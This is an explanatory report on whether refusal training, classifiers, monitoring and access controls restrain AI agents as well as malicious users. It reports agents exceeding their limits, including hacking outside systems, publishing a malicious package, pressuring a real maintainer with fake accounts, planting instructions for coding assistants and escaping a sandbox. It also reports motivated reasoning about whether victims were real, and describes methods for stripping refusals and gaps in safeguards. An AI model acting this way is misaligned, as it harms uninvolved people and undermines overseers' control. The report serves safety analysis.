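# Refusal safeguards against human misuse and dangerous capabilities a misaligned model could use itself

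## How a dangerous capability can cause harm through a user or through the model itself

Companies that develop large AI models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. They also add other safeguards, including safety classifiers, which are separate detectors that read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. Access controls, such as identity checks and account bans, limit who may use the model. Developers built these safeguards mainly to deal with people who want a model's help in causing harm, and most of the measures leave the model's knowledge and skill unchanged. But many models now work as agents that run commands, use the internet and carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that is able to do something dangerous might do it without being asked.

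The ability to find and exploit software flaws is "dual use", meaning it has both harmful and beneficial uses. A flaw can let an outsider read data or run commands on somebody else's machine, and exploiting it means writing the input or code that does this. Security staff need the same skill to find flaws before intruders do. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the AI capabilities that help defenders fix vulnerabilities can also help attackers steal credentials and speed up attacks. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model is close to the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

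### A criminal asks for an attack

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them broke into a software provider, used that access to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, and then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate cloud accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In most of the operations Anthropic describes, people still picked the targets and looked over the stolen data, but much of the work in between was automated.

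An attacker does not need their own account. In one case, intruders stole a victim's API key, a secret string that gives programs access to a model on the developer's servers, and used it to run further attacks for roughly three weeks. An identity check on the account holder would presumably have found a legitimate business. Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and points to extra safeguards that limit harmful cyber work on them. That is encouraging, although the company could not count misuse it failed to detect.

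### A model breaks in to finish its task

Suppose an honest user asks an agent to collect last quarter's sales figures and put them in a report. Some of the figures are on a server for which the agent has no password, and the server runs an old program with a known flaw. A well-behaved agent tells the user that it lacks access, but a different agent exploits the flaw, reads the database and hands in a complete report. There was no harmful request to refuse, because the user never asked for an attack and may never learn of one.

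The sales report is hypothetical, but Anthropic disclosed real break-ins in the summer of 2026. They happened during cybersecurity tests in which the model's assigned task was to hack something. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the first account of them. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company's machine. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds for the public.

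In the longest of these episodes, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named a package missing from PyPI, the public registry for Python code. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the fictional company to install it. Registering required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI took it down about an hour later. One belonged to a security company, and the model collected the company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure. Nobody had told the model to attack this company, and it had not known that the company existed.

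This can also happen without a misconfigured network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. That may well be right, but tests that begin with an instruction to hack can't show whether it is.

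### What each path needs

Successful misuse requires a malicious person with access to the model, through an account or a stolen key. That person needs a way past the safeguards, often a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The model also has to be capable of the attack.

A misaligned model can cause harm without a malicious person or a jailbreak. As with human misuse, the model has to have the dangerous capability. It also has to be disposed to act harmfully in that situation and be able to act, which in practice means having tools, credentials or a network connection. Finally, human or automated oversight has to fail to stop it.

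The dangerous capability is the only element the two accounts share. Identity checks that keep out criminals would not stop the agent with the sales report, because its user is honest. If a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) keeps an agent off the network, a criminal can still copy out the model's answer and run the attack from another machine. If the model could not exploit software flaws, neither attack would succeed unless the skill came from somewhere else.

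Hacking is a special case among these requirements because it can supply some of the others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns about models that combine strong cyber capability with the ability to work for long stretches undirected. If such a model could bypass sandboxing or monitoring, OpenAI might lose its ability to track and limit every other risk. Knowing how to make a pathogen does not help a model bypass these controls, and OpenAI's required safeguards reflect this difference. For both biological and cyber capability at the level it calls High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before outside release. For High cyber capability, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company.

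OpenAI notes that robust refusals and usage monitoring, which it designs with malicious users in mind, can also limit what a misaligned model does with its own capabilities or with another model's. It also groups misaligned models with models that an adversary has subverted. An adversary could do this, to use an example that is not OpenAI's, by planting instructions on a web page that an agent will read. Planting the instructions is misuse, since a person is deliberately using the model to cause harm. But the user in the conversation is innocent and the agent does the damage by itself, so defending against this requires checking the agent's actions.

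### Capability and propensity, suppression and removal

A model's capability is what it is able to do, and its propensity is how likely it is to do it in a given situation. A model may be able to write an exploit but almost never write one, in which case a test that only prompts it for exploits will measure its propensity rather than its capability. OpenAI therefore measures dangerous capabilities on versions of its models that hardly ever refuse. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since better tools or prompts may reveal more capability.

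Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. A misaligned model pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend.

Suppression lowers a model's propensity to use a dangerous capability but leaves the capability in the weights, the learned numbers that store what the model knows. Refusal training is a form of suppression, so a jailbreak can still reach the knowledge. Removal eliminates the capability, so neither a user nor the model itself can use it. Data filtering (leaving chosen material out of the training data) and unlearning (changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge) both aim at removal, though many unlearning methods only hide the knowledge.

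Suppressing a capability and removing it can look identical from outside, because in both cases the model doesn't produce the exploit. But the model still has a suppressed capability, and a determined user may find wording that gets around the refusal. Refusal training may also not affect a misaligned model's own actions, if it taught the model to turn down requests and the model came up with the harmful step itself while pursuing another goal.

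### Recklessness and hidden goals

A misaligned model may pursue the goal its user gave it by means nobody intended, like the agent that hacked a server to finish a sales report. The term also covers the case people often picture, in which a model has a secret long-term aim and behaves well until it has a chance to act.

The Claude break-ins look like this more modest kind of misalignment. Anthropic published a longer assessment in September 2026, and had by then found a fourth case. The assessment describes recklessness, where a model tends to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm, and biased reasoning, where it interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

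In July, Anthropic had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models believed they were in a simulation. To test whether that belief fully explained their behavior, Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the recorded episode with edited evidence. Adding signs that the system was real just before the model committed to publishing the package raised the share of re-runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went on to act outside its sandbox stayed near 45%.

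More explicit interventions worked better. When a line of output stated that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued the upload by its original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the model's context, but 40% of the time three turns later.

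A reckless model can therefore respond to information that is clear and recent enough. Explicit limits on the task, repeated as the work goes on, are a real but imperfect safeguard against such a model. They would be a poor safeguard against a model with a hidden goal, because lack of information would not be the problem. That model would have a reason to comply whenever it expected someone to be watching, so good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence that it was safe. Safeguards against it would have to work even when it was trying to get round them.

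Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for assessing misalignment risk. Google begins periodic assessments once a model is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough to get around basic oversight, that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The threshold is based on capability, so a model could cross it without having any hidden goal.

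Careless and deliberate harm are not always easy to tell apart. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that operators would not read, against 13% otherwise. The difference is not large, and the model never tried to hide what it had done, but it is not quite what one would expect from simple carelessness. If the capability is removed, developers don't have to tell the two apart, because a model that cannot exploit a flaw won't do so carelessly or deliberately.

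### What securing the weights protects

An API model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's servers. It is well secured if outsiders can neither copy the weights nor retrain them. According to Google, someone who obtains or alters the weights may be able to remove the safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it. For example, a thief could run the model without a classifier and train out its refusals. Anyone can do this when a developer publishes the weights, which is a clear reason to remove a dangerous capability beforehand, but a well-secured API model does not face this problem.

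This kind of security comes in degrees. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, Google recommends a level designed to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, and thinks the cost of a higher level is probably not justified. Some developers also let customers train a model further through the API. A model counts as well secured only if the developer keeps control of this further training too.

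Securing the weights keeps the other safeguards in place, although customers and people with stolen keys can still misuse the model by sending requests. It does much less about a misaligned model, which is already running on the developer's machines with everything it has learned and acts through the tools people give it. To break into someone's server, the model needs a connection and a security flaw, but it does not need to take its weights along. Anthropic reports that fifteen outside machines ran Claude's package even though Claude did not copy itself out in any of the first three incidents. Google points out that weight security does protect against a model exfiltrating itself, which is one harmful thing a misaligned model might try.

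Containment means limiting what an AI system can access or affect. It is separate from protecting model weights, since a developer can guard its weights well and still leave a test environment connected to the internet. The word "security" often covers both, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses it to mean containment when it lists security measures alongside monitoring and alignment.

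A dangerous capability can also cause harm before a model is publicly released. Google requires an acceptable assessment of misuse risk only before external deployment, but for misalignment it also looks at high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an internal test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

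In its 2025 framework, OpenAI lists unlearning and data filtering, which act on the capability itself, only as safeguards against malicious users. Against a misaligned model, it accepts "lack of autonomous capability" as an argument for safety but offers no safeguard that would bring this about. Evaluators only test whether the model has the capability. OpenAI also holds that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. It has since said that it will revise the framework, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists misuse and misalignment together as risks to protect against in outside deployment.

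OpenAI's position is reasonable if the other safeguards still work when the model itself is the threat. If they don't, the capability is the only requirement for harm that a developer can still target, and the developer would have to weigh how completely it can remove hacking skill against what defenders would lose. It remains an open question whether a model that outsiders can reach only through a well-secured API still needs its dangerous capabilities removed, or whether controlling how people and the model use them is enough.

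## Refusal training and whether it restrains the model's own actions

### How refusal training works

A language model is first trained to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. It may learn a lot about malware or poisons from them, but it does not yet consistently refuse requests. If a prompt looks like the start of a set of instructions, the model tends to continue the instructions.

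The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on much smaller sets of chosen examples. For refusal training, some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, and others pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer, because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything. Developers usually also train the model on comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes that answer more likely and the other one less likely. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) describes safety training as several rounds of fine-tuning on a mix of malicious and harmless data.

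Refusal training suppresses a capability without removing it, and developers want to keep much of the knowledge. A model that declines to write ransomware can usually still explain to someone defending a hospital network how ransomware works.

### Why jailbreaks get past it

Developers can train a model on only a limited number of harmful requests, and the model has to generalise from these to everything else it should refuse. Some jailbreaks exploit gaps in this generalisation, for example by wrapping a request in a story so that it no longer resembles the requests the model learned to refuse. Other jailbreaks exploit habits the model also learned in training, such as staying in a role or following detailed instructions, which can conflict with refusing.

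Halloran found that two small open models could often be jailbroken even though they refused nearly all the harmful requests in a standard test. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of the requests and Qwen3-4B refused 99%. Other language models then tried to jailbreak them, with up to 20 attempts at each of 200 harmful goals. Even when the attacking models still had their own safety training, they succeeded on between 37% and 75% of the goals, depending on which model attacked which. Both target models are small, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial models.

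Refusal training can also miss a subject almost entirely. Without a jailbreak, the same Llama model that refused 98% of requests in the first test gave useful help with 98% of a thousand cyberattack requests.

### Turning refusal off while the skill survives

People who can change a model's weights can get past its refusals more reliably than by rewording a request. They can fine-tune the model again on data that includes harmful answers, or they can edit what researchers call the refusal direction. A model represents a request as long lists of numbers. By comparing the numbers for harmful and harmless requests, Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 a single direction in the space of these numbers that largely controls whether a model refuses. If someone alters the weights so that the model can't produce activity along that direction, it refuses far less.

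Halloran applied both methods to six open models with 4 to 14 billion weights. The refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98% to 25% after fine-tuning and to 10% after the edit. Models that reason at length before answering lost a smaller share of their refusals, though they refused less to begin with. One version of Qwen3-4B still refused 71% of requests after the edit, down from 81%.

The edited models' scores on seven general tests fell by about 2% on average, compared with 13% for the fine-tuned models. All six edited models became at least slightly more useful for cyberattacks, and Qwen3-4B went from helping with 68% of the attack requests to helping with 98%. Fine-tuning, by contrast, made half of the models less useful for cyberattacks. The edit involves no training, so the models must already have had the knowledge they used afterwards.

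Customers who fine-tune a model through an API can do similar damage if the developer doesn't control what they train it on. Halloran cites earlier work in which researchers mixed a small share of harmful examples into ordinary training data, got the data past OpenAI's checks and cut GPT-4o's refusals by as much as 96%.

### Two readings of what the training teaches

Whether refusal training also restrains a model that acts without being asked depends on what the model learned from it. On a narrow reading, the model learned to recognise and refuse certain kinds of request. An agent halfway through a long task reads the output of its last command and writes the next one, without a person asking it for anything forbidden. Nothing would then trigger a refusal, even if the next command broke into somebody's server.

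On a broad reading, training on examples of refusals has taught the model a general aversion to harm, though "aversion" here doesn't imply that the model feels anything. This aversion would lead the model both to refuse harmful requests and to leave a stranger's server alone when acting on its own.

If the broad reading is right, a model that can recognise an action as harmful should avoid it, whether it is answering a question or working on a task. It should also attack less when it learns that a target is a real person. If the narrow reading is right, the model could call an action harmful when asked and still take it during a task, because a direct question about harm looks like the training examples and a half-finished hacking task doesn't.

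They also differ on what should happen when somebody removes refusals in one subject. If refusal is a collection of separate habits, refusals in other subjects should survive. If it comes from a general aversion, the damage should show up in other subjects and in what the model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful.

Alternatively, the aversion could be real but weak. It might hold in conversation, where the model loses nothing by refusing, but fail when it would keep the model from finishing its task. The model's behavior would then look much like what the narrow reading predicts, but developers would need to strengthen an existing disposition instead of teaching a new one.

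### Removing refusals in one subject

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, to stop refusing requests in one subject. This was either cybersecurity or "safety", a broad category of dangerous requests drawn from several public tests. They then measured refusals in seven subjects. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused in four of them.

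| Model | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 67 | 94 | 97 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, cybersecurity refusals removed | 6 | 64 | 95 | 99 |
| Mistral-7B, safety refusals removed | 10 | 37 | 40 | 97 |
| Qwen-7B, original | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen-7B, cybersecurity refusals removed | 10 | 91 | 95 | 100 |
| Qwen-7B, safety refusals removed | 13 | 18 | 62 | 71 |

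Removing cybersecurity refusals had fairly contained effects, especially in Qwen, but removing safety refusals did much more damage. Mistral's refusals of requests involving bias fell from 97% to 40%, although the researchers had not targeted bias. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by about one point at most. Mixing in examples of refusals from the affected subjects repaired only some of the damage. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals returned to their original level, but its bias refusals recovered only to 57%.

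The subjects that overlapped most in Mistral's internal activity before any removal also tended to lose the most refusals. Its activity on safety requests overlapped with its activity on all the other subjects, while cybersecurity requests overlapped mainly with safety requests.

These results are evidence against the idea that refusals are separate habits, one for each subject, but weaker evidence for a general aversion to harm. Mushtaq and colleagues measured only how the models answered requests, and a model with one shared detector for harmful-looking requests would produce the same results. They call the spread "emergent misalignment", a term from earlier work in which models trained to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. But a model that refuses less often has not necessarily started to do harm unasked.

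Another reason for caution is that Halloran and Mushtaq et al. both examined the models' internal activity at the end of the request, just before the answer begins. An agent may be hundreds of commands past that point when it comes up with a harmful step. The same internal activity might appear there too, but neither study tested for it.

### Replaying the UK incident

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested more directly how models behave when they choose a harmful step themselves. UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models in the summer of 2026, and in 10 of the runs an agent acted against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 attempts. Anthropic's added safeguards against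 cyber misuse were off.

In the worst run, Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a practice network. It searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a small project whose description happened to match the exercise's theme. It submitted a malicious code change to the project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to plant instructions for AI coding assistants working on the project. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

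In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers then replayed this run with altered information (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). A model can hold only so much text at once, so during a long task it occasionally writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications. Some removed things the model had cited as signs of a simulation. Others stated outright that the internet was live, that the maintainer was outside the scope of the exercise and that an attack would have consequences for real people.

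The researchers let the model continue the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access made up the results of its commands. Separately, from the same summary, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and what was in scope, which let them compare what it did with what it said about the same situation. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 per model.

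After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it still prepared or attempted the attack in all 25 runs. If the broad reading were correct, information about a real victim should have lowered that rate.

The researchers also tried adding an instruction not to attack to the summary. Mythos 5 then attacked in 3 of 25 runs, down from 25 of 25, though any attacks are alarming. An explicit prohibition stopped Mythos 5 most of the time, while facts about harm had made no difference, so it seems to have been following instructions more than avoiding harm. A real user would probably put such a limit in the original instructions, where it might have a stronger effect than in a summary.

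Mythos 5 showed the most extreme gap between judgement and conduct, but five other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The size of the gap depends on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

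By the time the replay starts, Mythos 5 has already posted a message on the project's page with hidden instructions for AI assistants. Models that stopped attacking usually left the message up. This also fits badly with a general aversion to harm, because we would expect a person who realised they had set a trap for a stranger to remove it.

### What the models wrote while attacking

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they arrived at these actions, although it may not reflect everything that influences them. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. On the narrow reading, we would expect the other runs to lack such reasoning, since the model was looking for a way into a network and nothing prompted it to consider whether it should refuse.

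The runs in which harm did come up are harder to interpret. The models often argued that the target was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues found many of the arguments invalid. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for Claude's coding assistant, and Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the organisers, though many human programmers use such files. It also treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

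Its answers also changed as the attack went on. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn, and Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. A separate model reviewed the command results from these runs and judged that in 18 of 25 they suggested the maintainer was real. Mythos 5's judgement seems to have shifted towards whatever would let it continue, so it would be too simple to say it steadily believed it was hurting someone.

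Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches convenient conclusions, because those models finish more tasks. They also suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They had no access to Anthropic's training data, so both ideas are conjectures.

The excuses could suggest that Mythos 5 has a weak aversion to harming real people. If it had none, it is odd that it tried so hard to argue that the person wasn't real. But it could also have learned to write acceptable-looking reasons without being restrained by them, and the replays can't show which explanation is right.

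When the researchers used summarised reasoning, between 15% and 45% of transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue with the task. They think the refusals came from a different model that was used only to summarise the reasoning. If so, the summarising model refused when given the material to process, while the model that had produced it carried on. The narrow reading would predict this contrast, but the evidence is suggestive at best, since the two models may have had quite different training.

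### A wider test and the newer models

A single incident might be a fluke, so the institute also built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each one specified which target was in scope and began with a summary of failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often a model went after an outsider, such as the maintainer of a public software project. They also classified the reasons that models gave for stopping short. These figures are from Järviniemi and colleagues:

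| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
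| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. A more capable model with the same disposition might have gone ahead, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do have higher rates of attempted attacks. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for text.

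Anthropic's newer models look much better. They rarely or never attacked, and they usually gave scope or harm as the reason. Taken at face value, this supports the broad reading for these models, since they held back without being asked to refuse anything. But they also raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

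GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely for that reason, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, whether or not the victims existed. In just 9% of the replays of the original incident, Mythos 5 considered whether its command results were simulated, so such suspicions probably don't explain why it kept attacking.

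### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four cases, separate from the UK one, in which the company's own tests went wrong. One was Mythos 5's malicious package. Three other Claude models were responsible for the rest, and they behaved differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Unlike Mythos 5, it recognised that the company was real, but it assumed the company was part of the task and rarely questioned this. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

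This resembles the effect of telling Mythos 5 not to attack. In both cases the model responded to a lack of permission, but knowing that the target was real was not enough to stop it. Permission matters in security work because it is often the only difference between a professional test and a crime. But a model that assumes it has permission unless told otherwise can do harm when its instructions are incomplete. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four cases stated which systems were in scope.

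An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into outsiders' accounts. It had spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real and had concluded that it was on a full replica. When it realised its mistake, it stopped at once. This is the clearest sign in the Anthropic cases of restraint that came from the model itself, but it does not seem to have been dependable, because the same model kept attacking in most re-runs. Some of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face break-in also voiced doubts or withdrew.

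In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it found that it could not abort its task. Anthropic has not yet examined this case in the same depth. If the account holds up, it suggests that giving agents a working way to stop would be a simple precaution.

Anthropic also built its own simulated versions of these situations. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. In the UK institute's wider test, the rates for those two newer models were 1% and 0.3%. The tests differ in several ways, and the newer models took harmful actions in Anthropic's version only after stating that the environment was simulated. Still, the gap is too large for any single figure to represent how often these models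 would attack an outsider.

All of these results come from hacking exercises run under unusual conditions. In Anthropic's four cases, the models had some excuse for misreading the evidence, because the prompt described a simulation. The UK replays removed most of that excuse by stating that the internet was live and the maintainer real, but the replays were also simulated, so a model would have been right to doubt those statements. Safety classifiers were off in both sets of incidents, which makes them a fair test of what training achieves by itself but a poor guide to how often a released product would do the same.

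A single example from outside cybersecurity offers a little evidence of the same mismatch between what a model says about an action and what it does while pursuing a goal. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 described price fixing as unethical but later talked itself into doing it.

Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training, but found that it had generally declined from one released model to the next. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. So training can apparently improve how a model reasons during a task, even if teaching it to refuse requests does not.

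None of these studies isolates the effect of refusal training, which is only one part of how developers shape a model's behaviour. A more direct test would compare a model with a copy whose refusals researchers have removed, using ordinary tasks in which a harmful shortcut is available. Neither Halloran nor Mushtaq and colleagues did this with their altered models. If the altered model took the shortcut more often, that would suggest refusal training helps restrain the model's own actions. If the two behaved alike, developers would need to find another way to produce that restraint.

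## Which classifiers, monitors and access limits still work when the model is the threat

Safeguards outside the model don't depend on its refusal training. A classifier can block instructions for making nerve gas even if the model would write them, and an agent with no network connection can't break into a stranger's server. But some of these safeguards work by detecting human misuse, so they don't help when the model causes harm without anyone trying to misuse it.

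| Safeguard | What it reads or controls | What it can stop | Does it assume a human adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | What people and tools send to the model | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Mostly, including people who plant instructions on web pages |
| Output classifier | What the model writes | Dangerous content, before anyone receives it | No |
| Account monitoring and bans | Patterns across a customer's requests | Repeated misuse by the same customer | Bans do, monitoring only partly |
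| Identity checks and vetted access | Who the customer is | Use by people the developer doesn't trust | Yes |
| Weight security | Who or what can copy or change the weights | Theft, tampering and a model copying itself out | Mostly |
| Review of agents' actions | Commands, their results and often the model's written reasoning | Harmful actions, if the review is quick enough | No |
| Restricted permissions | Tools, passwords, files and network connections | Actions that need something the agent lacks | No |

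### What a classifier can recognise

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2025, are language models that check a conversation as it happens. The "constitution" is a written set of rules about which content is acceptable. Other language models use these rules to write many harmful and harmless examples, and developers train the classifiers on them. One classifier checks what goes into the main model, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

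Anthropic claims in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that its safeguards, which include these classifiers, make "universal" jailbreaks much harder to find, and that it can respond quickly if someone finds one. Universal jailbreaks work on most questions in a subject and still produce detailed answers. Anthropic applies AI Safety Level 3 protections to models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It worries most about universal jailbreaks because it thinks such a person would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

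The main evidence comes from a public challenge in which people tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that they needed about 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. In the earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version of the classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak that gave about as much detail as an unprotected model on most of the questions.

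Answers from the successful jailbreaks in the public challenge also scored lower than an unprotected model's on seven of the eight questions, although this was partly because participants moved on once they had a passing score. Anthropic points out that it ran the challenge on older classifiers. The ones it released are smaller and are meant to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to get past.

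Most of these figures are of little use for judging the risk from a misaligned model. The 50 hours measure how long a person takes to find a jailbreak that works. A model acting on its own doesn't need to jailbreak itself, so it wouldn't lose any detail that way. Anthropic says its protection is weaker when a small amount of guidance is enough to cause harm. It considers this less likely for weapons, but a misaligned agent may need only one successful action.

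An output classifier can still help, because it checks the text regardless of who wanted it. If a misaligned model tried to email someone a recipe for nerve gas, a classifier on its outgoing messages could block the recipe, just as it would if a terrorist had asked the model for it.

Hacking is harder to judge from the text. The command that exploits a flaw may be the same in a paid security test and in a break-in, so a classifier that is given only the command has to block both or allow both. In the example of the agent collecting sales figures, an input classifier would receive an ordinary request for a report. An output classifier could detect the hacking only if it checked the commands the agent sent to the server as well as the finished report.

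Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful classifiers afterwards to find jailbreaks that the real-time ones missed. It says it can often adjust its defences within 1 to 10 days. That is fast compared with a weapons project that takes months, but an agent could finish a cyberattack long before the defences are adjusted.

### Bans and identity checks

Account monitoring looks at many requests together because forty questions about a pathogen can reveal a plan that a single question would not. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists automated detection, human investigators, bans and contact with law enforcement. One test it proposes for these measures is counting how many accounts a tester can create without being caught. This test makes sense for a criminal who keeps returning under new names, but not for a misaligned model, which doesn't need an account with its own developer.

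Monitoring could still reveal what a misaligned model is doing, because its commands would appear in the customer's traffic. But the usual response, banning the customer, would cut off someone innocent while the same model kept working for everyone else. Developers would instead have to stop the agent, and perhaps withdraw the model until they understood what had happened.

Identity checks do even less, because an agent can attack someone while working for an honest customer. Vetting customers can also lead to the removal of a safeguard that would have limited the model. Anthropic may let a business with a legitimate need use a model without the real-time classifiers, after staff check that the organisation is genuine, complies with Anthropic's policies and has good information security. Anthropic also pays outside firms to look for leaked API keys, especially from these exempt customers.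 These precautions are reasonable against misuse, but a trustworthy customer doesn't make the model more trustworthy, and the output classifier is one of the few safeguards that could have caught either a malicious customer or a misaligned model. Developers could compensate by reviewing the actions of exempt customers' agents more closely.

### Security and permissions

Weight security helps against both threats, but a misaligned model can do a lot of harm without copying its weights elsewhere. Google bases its security levels on a framework from RAND, an American research organisation. Google recommends much stricter levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research than for models that could help with cyberattacks. A thief could use a stolen AI research model to build something more dangerous. Google acknowledges that RAND's framework wasn't specifically designed for these risks.

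Some security measures also restrict a running model. For example, Google suggests processing untrusted inputs inside a sandbox, which could reduce the damage if instructions on a web page took over an agent.

Restricting permissions is more direct. If the agent with the sales report has no connection to the protected server, nobody has to work out whether it means harm. OpenAI suggests limiting an agent's access to the internet, passwords and files, and how much it can carry over from one task to another. It also proposes "canary evaluations", which test whether a model can escape from a deliberately weaker version of the controls. If it can, the developer gets a warning before the real controls fail.

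Restricting an agent's permissions limits how useful it can be. A company that wants an agent to fix its servers has to give it access to them. Permissions also depend on software, which may have flaws that a capable model can find.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then uploaded its work. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

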